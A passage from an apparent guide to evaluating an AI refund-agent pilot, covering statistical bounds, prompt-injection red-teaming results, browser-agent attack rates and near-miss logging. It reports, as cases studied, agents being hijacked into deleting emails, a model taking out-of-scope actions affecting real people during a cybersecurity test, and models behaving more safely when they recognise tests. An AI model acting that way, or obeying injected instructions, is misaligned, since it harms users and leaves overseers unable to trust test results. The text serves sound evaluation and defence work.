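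If the shop started at 50% confidence, it would again need nearly 1.8 million cases, so the prior evidence would have spared it almost no testing. Strigini likewise concludes from the work on cars that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on the confidence before it. Prior evidence can replace much of the testing, but the argument for expansion then rests mostly on that evidence, so the committee should examine it at least as closely as the pilot.

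Simulation is a cheap way to test many cases. By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. The shop could run its agent on 1.8 million old or invented refund requests in a copy of its systems, with no customer at risk. However, a simulation contains only the situations that its builders included. If a leak happens only when two customers share an address and nobody thought to simulate that, the simulation will miss it no matter how many cases it runs. The shop can partly check the simulation by comparing its rate of ordinary errors with the pilot's, since these errors are frequent enough to count in both. If the rates differ, the shop has little reason to trust the simulation about leaks.

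### One flaw, many cases

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent and that neither the mix of cases nor the system changes. Strigini accepts that such assumptions are normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful because a claim that fails under the best possible conditions is certainly too optimistic. The figure of 200 leaks a year is therefore what the shop can claim under the best conditions.

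The cases may not be independent, because software tends to fail in the same way whenever the same conditions arise. Suppose the 9,000 cases came in 300 batches of 30 nearly identical requests, such as customers returning the same faulty kettle, and the agent leaks either in every case in a batch or in none. The shop then has only 300 independent observations, and its upper bound is 1 bad batch in 100. At the proposed volume it would see about 20,000 batches a year, of which up to 200 could be bad within that bound, producing 6,000 leaks.

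Real cases fall between complete independence and complete repetition. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how assessors can include their doubts about independence in a conservative bound instead of assuming independence. A simpler precaution is to report both the number of cases and how many different products, policies and types of request the pilot covered.

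### A different mix of cases

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability always depends on the environment in which it runs. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

Suppose foreign-currency refunds make up 1% of the pilot's cases but would make up 10% after expansion, because the shop plans to include its overseas customers. The agent leaks details in 1 in 500 of these refunds and never in any others. The pilot would contain 90 of them and have an 84% chance of showing no leaks. After expansion, the agent would handle about 60,000 foreign-currency refunds a year and leak details in about 120.

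Breaking the results down by type of case would have shown the committee the risk. Only 90 of the 9,000 clean cases were foreign-currency refunds. For those alone, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3.3%, which is far too high to support any claim about them.

The shop could also make the pilot harder than production. According to Salako and colleagues, this works if the difficult types of case are more common in the test than in real use and the cases within each type resemble the real ones. The failure rate in production should then be no higher than in the test. If foreign-currency refunds made up 30% of the pilot, it would contain 2,700 of them, and the chance of missing the flaw would fall below 1%. The weakness is that the team may be wrong about which cases are difficult.

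### Model updates during the pilot

Suppose the supplier replaces the agent's underlying model after 20 days. The old version has handled 6,000 cases without a leak, and the new one handles another 3,000 without a leak before the pilot ends. If only the new version's cases count, the upper bound on the leak rate rises to 1 in 1,000, or about 600 leaks a year. Earlier cases may also no longer count if the shop rewrites the agent's instructions, connects it to another tool or edits the refund policy it reads.

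Under IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, a "proven in use" record counts only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions. Salako and colleagues think one could reasonably call this too strict. Small changes seldom make a system much less reliable, so the old record is still relevant, but it is hard to say how much weaker the evidence becomes.

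Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a small change made to fix a fault deserves suspicion. It can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the new one could be. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. Repairs also tend to remove the common faults first. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. So even if a team fixes every problem it finds during a pilot, the much-improved agent may still have all of its rarest faults.

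Salako and colleagues tried to calculate how much a past record should count in a new setting. In their example, a company has tested a car in one city and wants to use it in another where conditions are probably no harder. Clean miles in the first city can reduce the number needed in the second, sometimes to zero, but the reduction depends on exactly what the company can justify believing about the two cities. Past a certain point, more clean miles in the first city even increase the number needed in the second. This happens because the method assumes the worst case the company hasn't ruled out, which here is that a car with an excellent record in the first city is very unsafe in the second.

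Evidence about a separate safeguard may remain more reliable after a model update than evidence about the model itself. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car's overall failure rate might stay roughly constant while its learning components change, if a simple safety subsystem prevents most accidents. The shop might have a filter that blocks account numbers in outgoing messages. Updating the model doesn't change the filter's code, but the new model could write account numbers in a format the filter doesn't recognise, so the team should test the two together.

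The simplest policy is to freeze the version during the pilot. If the shop can't do that because the supplier controls the updates or the team finds a dangerous fault, it should record which version handled each case and report the clean cases for each version separately. It can also run the new version on the old cases before release to check whether the update broke anything that used to work, but these reruns don't add to the new version's count of live cases.

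### Why results shrink as a programme spreads

Even when the system stays the same, its results often get worse as more people use it, because a pilot rarely takes place in typical conditions. Customers who volunteer to try a new service may be more patient and more comfortable with software than those who have no choice. Managers tend to start at a branch with tidy records and willing staff. The project team may read the logs every morning and correct an outdated policy document within the hour, but nobody will have time to do that for every branch later.

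The best measurements of this effect come from outside AI. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) studied a programme run by Opower, which mailed households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours' and suggesting ways to save. By February 2013 the programme had included 111 randomised trials at 58 US electric utilities, covering 8.6 million households. Random assignment made the estimates for each site reliable.

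At the first ten sites, with 508,295 households, the reports reduced electricity use by about 1.7% in the first year. Few pilots have so much data. Allcott used it to predict the savings at the next 101 sites, adjusting for differences such as house size and electric heating. The later sites saved 1.26% on average, which his two methods had overestimated by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points. In a national programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. The method with the larger error had wrongly raised the prediction because more homes at the later sites had electric heating.

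The utilities taking part and the customers they chose differed between sites, while the reports hardly changed. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to join early, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities also began with households that used a lot of energy and had more to save, then extended the programme to others. Investor-owned utilities mostly joined later and got weaker results. Keen volunteers could not explain the difference in results, since households received the reports automatically and only about 0.6% opted out in the first year.

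Utilities often started with heavy users because they expected larger savings there. But the early mix of utilities had very little to do with picking the best performers. According to Opower's co-founder, neither the company nor the utilities knew much in advance about how results would differ between utilities. An honest team can therefore end up with a flattering pilot just by working with whoever is willing. In an earlier experiment, researchers hung similar comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb and found effects three to six times larger than those at Opower's first ten sites.

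Allcott also describes a medical case where staff skill mattered. Two large trials in the 1990s found that surgery to clear the carotid artery in the neck was relatively effective, but only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates could take part. Use of the operation nearly doubled afterwards. Death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and drugs might have been better for some patients.

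These studies can't tell us how much an AI pilot's results will shrink. Allcott measured energy savings, while the shop is worried about rare failures. He also notes that early results can understate later ones, because a programme may achieve less at the first organisations to try it if they already have other good programmes in place. The study shows that more data from the same kind of site doesn't correct the bias. If the shop has 40 branches, it would learn more by piloting the agent at five chosen at random than by running a longer pilot at its best one. It could also have ordinary branch staff run the agent for the last few weeks, with the project team stepping in only for emergencies.

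### Carrying evidence to a new scope

Some evidence still applies after a system's scope changes, and Srivastava proposes rules for deciding which. Under these rules, evidence gathered while the system had less authority, or while people reviewed its work more closely, never justifies giving it more authority or less review. Evidence from a lower volume can apply at a higher one, but only if the team states, justifies and tests the assumption that makes it relevant.

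The rule about review is needed because the refund pilot's clean record reflects the work of both the agent and its reviewers, who examined every case before payment. Suppose the reviewers caught 85% of the leaks the agent would have caused. An upper bound of 1 in 3,000 on the leak rate with review then corresponds to about 1 in 450 without it. At the proposed volume, an agent working alone could cause about 1,330 leaks a year instead of 200, and the reviewed pilot would be no less likely to come out clean.

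The shop can learn more by recording what the agent proposed before anyone corrected it. But those records won't reveal errors that occur only when the agent pays customers directly, such as sending the same refund twice after a slow response from the bank. Live cases may also never produce some of the failures that a reviewer is there to stop, which is one reason to insert known bad cases.

Higher volume, by contrast, doesn't necessarily change how the agent handles each case. The shop might state its assumption as "The agent leaks details no more often per case at 1,644 cases a day than at 300, because it handles each case separately." The shop could test this by running the agent in shadow mode at the higher volume and looking for mixed-up records, timeouts and repeated actions. The assumption is false if two cases share memory when the system is busy.

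Srivastava's rules also limit how far such an assumption applies. The proposed volume can be at most six times the pilot's volume, and evidence from one transaction limit doesn't support a higher one. Tests of controls expire after 180 days, and a newer failure cancels an earlier pass. An assumption about one result doesn't cover another, so evidence that savings per case hold up at a higher volume doesn't support a claim about how many bad refunds reviewers catch. The numbers in these rules are policy choices that a company would have to adapt.

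In Srivastava's invented example, the tool that only recommends refunds qualifies for expansion on the assumption that 85% of the measured benefit per case will remain at the larger scale. It would still qualify at 70%, but the pilot would have to continue if the figure were 50% or if the team stated the assumption without ever testing it. Srivastava warns that the assumption rests on only eight weekly observations, which is little support for a fivefold increase.

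His rules say less about new settings and new groups of people, where the reasoning of Salako and colleagues is more useful. For the refund agent, the six parts of scope might work out as follows:

| Proposed change | What happens to the pilot's evidence |
|---|---|
| More authority | It does not carry; the shop tests the agent at the new level |
| Less human review | It does not carry; the shop measures results under the new review |
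| A higher refund cap | It does not carry above the cap in the pilot |
| More cases a day | It may carry up to six times the pilot's volume, with a stated and tested assumption |
| New software or a new branch | It may carry if there is good reason to think the new setting is no harder |
| New groups of customers | It may carry for types of case that the pilot covered in large numbers |

The shop proposes to handle about 5.5 times the pilot's volume, just inside Srivastava's limit. But the proposal would also cut human review from every case to about a third of them, and the pilot's clean record can't show what would happen under that change, whatever is assumed about volume. The shop could keep the volume within the reviewers' capacity of 600 cases a day, or measure the results of partial review before relying on it.

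## What adversarial test results show

During its pilot, the refund agent mostly deals with honest customers. If no one tried to defraud it that month, a clean record is no evidence that it can resist fraud. In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, people or programs deliberately attack a system and record which attacks succeed. The term "red teaming" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) reports that the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in 1812 in which red pieces represented the enemy.

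Testers often study prompt injection in agents. The attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. A refund agent is exposed to this attack because it reads messages from strangers all day.

The attack success rate is the share of attacks in a test that make the system do what the attacker wants. If testers make 200 attacks and obtain 10 improper refunds, the rate is 5%. Unlike the failure rate from a pilot, this rate depends on the testers' skill and persistence as well as on the system, because the testers choose the attacks.

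### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest public tests, which was sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies and held on a platform run by Gray Swan, a security company. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent was partway through an ordinary task, such as sorting email or fixing code, and the participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants couldn't single out a particular company.

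The participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, helped with the analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that participants successfully attacked every model at least once. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the competition, but the results still help explain what a success rate means.

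The attack success rate depends first on what the testers count. Participants could see how the agent responded to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted 67,634 attempts. The 8,648 successes are 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of all attempts. Testers can also count the scenarios in which at least one attack worked. Attacks on Opus 4.5 worked 0.5% of the time, but participants broke it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, or 35%. The share of scenarios is the more useful measure for a company that wants to know how many kinds of harm a determined group could cause.

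In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, roughly twice its headline attack success rate. An improper refund costs the shop $200 whether or not the agent hides it, so the shop would want to count every harmful action.

Someone also has to judge each result, and that is often another AI model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula for the rate a test will report on average:

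reported rate = (share of real successes the grader recognises × true rate) + (share of failed attacks the grader wrongly counts × (1 − true rate))

Suppose 1% of attacks on the refund agent succeed, and the grader detects 95% of those but also wrongly counts 2% of failed attacks as successes. The reported success rate would be 2.9%, and about two thirds of the reported successes would be mistakes. Grading errors can also make equally safe systems look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks on each of two systems succeed and the grader is 80% accurate on both, but the reported success rates are 60% and 46% because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each system.

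### One attempt or a hundred

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An attacker who can try 100 times therefore has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 0.63

The chance of at least one success is about 10% with 10 attempts and 98% with 392. Chouldechova and colleagues use 392 because a published comparison of two ways of attacking a model gave one method 392 attempts at each request and the other only one. The reported success rates were 89% for the first method and 31% for the second, but because the number of attempts differed, the comparison couldn't establish which was more effective.

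In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, CAISI staff tried five kinds of attack on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25.

Real attempts are seldom independent. The news site The Decoder reported results from a Gray Swan benchmark in which attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. An average can combine scenarios in which the attack almost never works with scenarios in which it works quite often, and repetition helps the attacker much less in the former.

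Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 document about the model's safety tests, reports 200 attack attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without extra safeguards or extended reasoning, 0.39% of the attempts succeeded. In this extreme case, all the successes came from one scenario. If they had been spread evenly and independently, about half the scenarios would have had at least one. A team could fix or forbid one such task, but would need a more general defence if the same number of successes were scattered over many tasks.

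The shop can also partly control the number of attempts. If it sends an account's requests to a person after three suspicious ones, a fraudster with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 3% chance per account. The limit would be less effective against someone who can open hundreds of accounts, or who can practise on a copy of the model elsewhere.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test reuses a list of known attacks, while an adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the system responds, as a real fraudster might.

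In CAISI's tests, the strongest attack already in a public test suite succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK institute then developed attacks for that model, and their best one succeeded 81% of the time. They measured the attacks on different tasks from the ones they had used to develop them, so the increase didn't come from tailoring the attacks to the test questions. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces. A team that had seen only the 11% result would have badly underestimated what a specialist could do. The model dates from 2024, but a team could make the same mistake with any model.

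A test built from attacks on weak models can make a strong model look almost invulnerable. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues tried a selection of the successful attacks on every model. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much more vulnerable model, worked on Opus 4.5.

Tests also become less useful as developers learn from them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models succeeded more than 62,000 times. On a set of attacks drawn from that competition, most models broke the rules in nearly every kind of task within ten attempts. By 2026 Anthropic had retired the benchmark based on those attacks because its own models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

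The replacement benchmark uses 1,130 attacks in 28 new scenarios. Without extra safeguards, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic later reported its best result yet on this benchmark with Claude Mythos 5.1. This progress is real, but a near-perfect score on an old test doesn't show whether the model would resist attacks invented after the test was written.

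### Settings, safeguards and severity

How well a model resists attacks can depend on the job it is doing. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in a restricted coding environment, across 200 attempts. When the model used a graphical interface with extended reasoning, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

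The same option can make a model safer in one type of test and more vulnerable in another. In Anthropic's card for Opus 5, attacks on Opus 4.8 in coding tests succeeded in 7% of attempts with extended reasoning and 17% without it. In browser tests, the rate was 31.5% with extended reasoning and 17.8% without it. Results for Claude Mythos 5 also varied by test. On the new public benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts only 2.6% of the time, but in the browser tests, without safeguards, 29.7% of single attempts succeeded. A shop that runs its refund agent in a browser would therefore learn little from a supplier's excellent coding score.

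An average also combines harms of very different severity. CAISI's five kinds of attack ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. Their success rates varied widely around the 57% average. Stealing files had a low success rate, but CAISI argues that the damage would be serious enough to require attention anyway. Running a malicious program, another of the five, was both likely to succeed and dangerous. For the refund agent, the shop should at least separate attacks that obtain one small refund from attacks that expose other customers' bank details.

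### The Claude in Chrome pilot

Anthropic published attack rates as it expanded the pilot of its browser agent, Claude in Chrome. The extension lets the company's AI read web pages, click and type in a user's browser, where the user may be logged in to email and other accounts. Anthropic announced the pilot on 26 August 2025 and limited it to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025).

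#### August 2025: 11.2% and 1,000 users

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) reports results from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without the new safety measures, 23.6% of attacks succeeded; with them, 11.2% did. In one test without the measures, Claude deleted a user's emails without asking for confirmation. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, the measures reduced the attack success rate from 35.7% to 0%. A committee that saw only this second result would have thought Claude much safer than the main test justified.

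Anthropic ran all these tests in an autonomous mode, in which Claude could take most actions without asking. In the pilot's default mode, Claude asked users before taking high-risk actions such as purchases. Anthropic also blocked financial sites and looked for testers whose work was not safety-critical. With roughly one attack in nine still succeeding, Anthropic relied on these limits to contain the damage.

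Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that it could be wise to release such a product without completely reliable protection. He acknowledged that Anthropic did not recommend the autonomous mode. His objection is strong against a general release but weaker against a small pilot, since Anthropic argued that internal tests could not reproduce the variety of real browsing and that it needed real use to discover new attacks.

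Before a wider release, Anthropic wanted to consider more kinds of attack and bring the rates "much closer to zero". It gave no number, so outsiders can't check whether later results met a limit set in advance.

#### November 2025: about 1% and all Max subscribers

On 24 November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers as a beta. By then the company had built an automated, adaptive attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Opus 4.5, the attacker succeeded on 8.0% of attempts with no safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones, so most of the reduction came from the improved safeguards. On Sonnet 4, an older model, the improved safeguards reduced the rate from 10.7% to 2.0%.

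Anthropic said that these improvements had informed its decision to expand, but also that a rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk". The 1.4% is the share of attacks the model encountered that succeeded, so it can't be used to work out how many environments the attacker broke at least once. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them at a 1.4% success rate would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. But if the successes were concentrated in a few environments, the attacker would have failed in most of the others.

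On 18 December Anthropic extended access to users on its Pro, Team and Enterprise plans. This time it cited months of real-world testing and announced no new attack rate.

#### 2026: a harder test and general availability

Anthropic made the extension generally available on every paid plan in 2026, after it had released Opus 5. As Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains, no attack in the original test now succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without the additional safeguards. Anthropic retired that test and adopted one with stronger attacks from professional red teamers. It also ran Opus 4.5 on the new test, which allows a rare comparison between what a company measured when it expanded a pilot and what it found later:

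| System | Earlier test | Harder 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 without safeguards | 8.0% | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5 with the strongest November 2025 safeguards | 1.4% | 16.7% |
| Opus 5 without safeguards | 0% | 3.8% |
| Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 with current safeguards | Not reported | 0% |
| Fable 5 with current safeguards | Not reported | 0.3% |

The system behind the November expansion let through about 1 attack in 70 on the test used at the time and about 1 in 6 on a later, harder one. On the first test, its safeguards stopped more than 80% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but on the second they stopped only about 5%. They had apparently been good at catching attacks Anthropic already knew about.

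The columns are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic changed more than the attacks. The grading model it used in November was no longer available, so it adopted a more capable grading process and had people review the successful attacks. The new process wrongly counts fewer attacks as successful, which would tend to lower the measured success rate. Anthropic also turned on extended reasoning, which had been off in November. In the browser tests of Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded more often with extended reasoning on, so this change may explain part of the increase for Opus 4.5. Comparisons within the 2026 column are more reliable, and they show a large improvement from Opus 4.5 to the newer systems.

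If Anthropic had treated 1.4% as a fixed property of the product, it would have been wrong by a factor of about twelve. The 16.7% still doesn't prove that the November expansion was a mistake, because real attackers may have been less skilled than the professionals, and users still had to approve many actions.

The newest results need similar caution. The system card for Opus 5 describes a browser test with 129 environments that Anthropic kept out of training and ten attempts in each. Its rate for Opus 5 without safeguards is 3.7%, so it is probably the same test. With current safeguards, testers broke none of the 129 environments, but by the calculation for clean pilots, up to about 2.3% of similar environments could still be breakable. Anthropic calls the test adaptive but doesn't say whether the red teamers could revise their attacks after encountering the newest safeguards. If they couldn't,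 a determined attacker might do better. Most of the protected models now score 0%, so this test too can no longer show which of them is safest.

With general availability, Claude could also act in the browser without the user approving each step, although users could switch this off. A program called a classifier first checks each action against the user's request, then allows or blocks it. Anthropic had run its attack tests without step-by-step approval from the beginning, so those results are relevant to the new arrangement. The experience of pilot users who approved high-risk actions themselves is much weaker evidence for it.

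#### Who did the testing

Anthropic chose the test, graded the results and decided whether they justified a release from which it would profit. It published the unflattering 16.7% figure and had a person check the successful attacks, both of which count in its favour. It reported that the remaining successful attacks on Fable 5 were all in low-severity scenarios, but it also decided what counted as low severity.

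Outsiders sometimes look for weaknesses in different places. *Claude's AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* (Udinmwen, July 2026) reported security researchers' warnings about a weakness in the Chrome extension itself, which a test of hostile web content might not cover. Majumdar and colleagues criticise AI red teaming for concentrating on the model and overlooking the software and people around it.

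Companies and outsiders can also disagree about what counts as a failure. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that a researcher got Anthropic's programming tool to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time, and that Anthropic replied that the tool was working as designed. Claude Code is a different product, so the 80% can't be compared with the browser results. But a buyer who reads only a supplier's success rate may not learn what the supplier didn't count as a failure. The shop could reduce this problem by writing its own list of unacceptable actions and paying an outside team to try to cause them.

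### Why the rate is not a probability of harm

An attack success rate describes what happens after someone attacks. To estimate yearly harm, the shop also needs to know how many attacks it will face and how much each success will cost:

expected yearly loss = attacks a year × success rate × loss per success

Suppose the success rate for the refund agent is 1% and each success costs $200. At the proposed volume of 600,060 cases a year, the expected loss depends almost entirely on a number that the test didn't measure:

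| Share of cases that are attacks | Attacks a year | Successful attacks | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 6 | 0.06 | $12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 600 | 6 | $1,200 |
| 1 in 100 | 6,000 | 60 | $12,000 |

This 1% is also different from the 1% of unsafe attempts in Srivastava's scenario, which is a share of all the agent's actions and includes ordinary errors. Using an attack success rate there would mean assuming that every customer is an attacker.

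The pilot may give the shop a rough idea of how often people attack, but that could change quickly because the number of attacks depends partly on how often they succeed. Fraudsters also repeat attacks that work rather than choosing at random from the testers' list. Suppose testers tried 100 different attacks once each, and the single success came from one that works every time. The measured success rate would be 1%, but once fraudsters discovered that attack, they would stop using the other 99. If they made 6,000 attempts a year, the shop would lose $1.2 million, four times its whole budget, instead of $12,000.

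There is some evidence that successful attacks can be reused. Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had once succeeded against Claude and GPT models, and at least half worked again on the same model. This was true even though the original success rates for the Claude models were only 0.5% to 1.3%.

Other features of a test can exaggerate the danger. Competition participants could read the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a real attacker would usually have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, and warn against reading them as the frequency of attacks or as a measure of security in real use. They did not study attackers who build up to a harmful request over several exchanges, who might succeed more often. Some models also recognise tests, as Anthropic reported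 of Claude Mythos 5, and may behave more safely in them than in real work.

### Decisions that attack tests can support

Attack tests are good for comparing versions of a system, as long as the attacks, attempts, grading and safeguards stay the same. On the browser test in the Opus 5 card, with extended reasoning and no safeguards, attacks succeeded on 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. The number of environments where at least one attack succeeded fell from 81 to 11. Both drops are large. In the tests with a graphical interface, by contrast, turning on a safeguard seemed to raise the rate for Opus 5 from 0.39% to 0.43%, but the difference was one more success in 2,800 attempts, which Anthropic rightly treated as noise.

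After a model update, the shop can rerun its old attacks along with its old cases. It also needs fresh attacks, since the supplier may have trained the new version to resist the old ones.

A test can also prove that a severe failure is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof", and that the failure rate then hardly matters. If testers make the refund agent reveal another customer's bank details once in 10,000 attempts, the shop knows that such a leak is possible and has a record of how it happened. That finding is often more useful than knowing that the pilot had no leaks. A test that finds no leak is weaker evidence, and its value depends on how hard capable people tried to cause one.

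Finally, the results can help the shop decide what the agent should be allowed to do. Anthropic kept its early browser agent away from financial sites while more than a tenth of attacks succeeded. If testers redirect a refund to a new bank account, the shop could have the payment system send refunds only to the customer's original card. An attacker who took control of the agent could still cause an improper refund, but could no longer choose where the money went. The shop could make that change without knowing how many attackers to expect.

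## Incidents and near misses

Besides attacking the refund agent to test it, the shop can look for near misses in the pilot. None of the 9,000 cases leaked bank details, but that result is still consistent with up to 200 leaks a year after expansion. Some of those cases may have come close to a leak, and the shop can learn from them how one would happen.

### Hazards, near misses and incidents

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

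Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide the path to harm into four stages. For a leak by the refund agent, these might be:

- Hazard: a flaw in the system. The agent can look up customers by surname.
- Situation: the flaw meets the outside world. A customer called Smith asks for a refund, and the shop has 40 customers called Smith.
- Near miss: an event that could have caused harm but didn't. The agent drafts a reply containing another Smith's bank details, and a filter blocks it.
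- Harm event: the reply reaches the wrong person.

Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, while the OECD requires actual harm for an incident and defines hazards broadly enough to include near misses. A pilot with 3 harmful events and 40 near misses could therefore report 3 incidents under the OECD definition or 43 under Wei and Heim's. The shop can avoid this confusion by counting near misses separately and using "incident" only for events that caused harm.

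### What stopped the harm

Suppose the agent writes two replies that contain another customer's bank details. The filter blocks one but misses the other, which goes out and bounces because the recipient mistyped their email address. Neither reply does any harm. The blocked reply is some evidence that the filter works, but the bounced reply exposes a gap in it, and the next reply the filter misses will probably be delivered.

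The blocked reply is limited evidence that the filter works. The shop knows what the filter caught but not what it missed, so it can't calculate a catch rate without other known bad cases, such as ones it inserts on purpose. The blocked reply also shows that the agent made a serious mistake, and the shop will depend on the filter whenever the agent repeats it.

Sometimes an outsider's safeguard prevents the harm, such as when a bank freezes an improper payment. The shop should treat this as luck unless it has arranged for the bank to do so and tested the arrangement. It is also luck when a reviewer assigned to check refund amounts happens to notice a wrong name in the message, because another reviewer might miss it, especially with more cases to check.

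### What to record

A useful log entry lets someone who wasn't there judge how serious the event was and whether it could happen again. An entry for the bounced reply might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | On day 17, in case 4,982, the agent emailed a customer a message containing another customer's bank details. The email bounced. An engineer found it on day 23. |
| Worst plausible harm | A stranger receives the details and uses them for fraud. |
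| What stopped it | Luck: the customer had mistyped the address. The reviewer checked only the refund amount, and the filter missed the account number because it contained spaces. |
| Exposure | The order search had timed out in 210 of the 4,982 cases so far, and any of them could have gone the same way. |
| Cause | After the timeout, the agent searched by surname and opened the wrong record. |
| Fix | The search tool now requires an order number, and the filter ignores spaces. The team reran all 210 cases before closing the entry. |

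This event caused no harm, so a log that ranked events by actual harm would put it below a refund that was $5 too large. Recording the worst plausible harm corrects that, provided the team considers only what could realistically have happened with slightly different luck, because almost any mistake could end in disaster with enough bad luck.

The cause should be specific enough to suggest a fix. "The agent made a mistake" would apply to every entry. The timeout points to something to change, and it is also a reason to worry about expansion, because timeouts may be more common at 1,644 cases a day than at 300.

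### How to read a count

A count of near misses means little without a denominator, the number of occasions on which one could have happened. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions outside the intended scope of a cybersecurity test, affecting real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off, so the 21% rate does not estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use.

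Incident forecasts also depend on the choice of denominator. The bounced email was one event in 4,982 cases, or one in the 210 cases that had a timeout. If timeouts rose from about 4% of cases to 20% after expansion, a forecast based on all cases would be too low by a factor of nearly five.

Reports of near misses can rise even as the agent becomes safer, because reviewers may be reporting a larger share of them. Suppose 50 near misses occur in the first two weeks of the pilot and reviewers report 10. The shop then trains the reviewers and simplifies the form. In the next two weeks, 40 near misses occur and reviewers report 20, so reports double while near misses fall. To check whether the agent or the reporting has changed, the shop could have the same auditor read 250 randomly chosen cases every two weeks, using the same definitions. If the auditor finds no more near misses than before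 while the reviewers report more, the reviewers have probably become better at reporting.

### Estimating the events nobody saw

The shop can estimate how many events it missed if it looks for them in two separate ways. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

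Suppose reviewers noticed 40 cases during the pilot in which the agent opened the wrong customer's record. A separate search of the agent's logs finds 30, and 12 of those are cases the reviewers had already noticed. The reviewers therefore found 12 of the 30 events in the log search, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all such events, their 40 must come from a total of about 100:

estimated total = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

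Together the two searches found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different events, so they missed about 42. The reviewers' 40% is much lower than the 85% in Srivastava's scenario, but the 85% is for bad refunds, which the reviewers look for. Nobody had asked them to check which records the agent opened.

The small overlap makes the estimate imprecise. A standard formula gives a 95% range of about 65 to 130 events.

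The calculation also assumes that the searches are independent, so that an event the reviewers noticed is neither more nor less likely to turn up in the log search. This is often false because some events are easier to find than others. Suppose 240 events really occurred, of which 40 were obvious and 200 were subtle:

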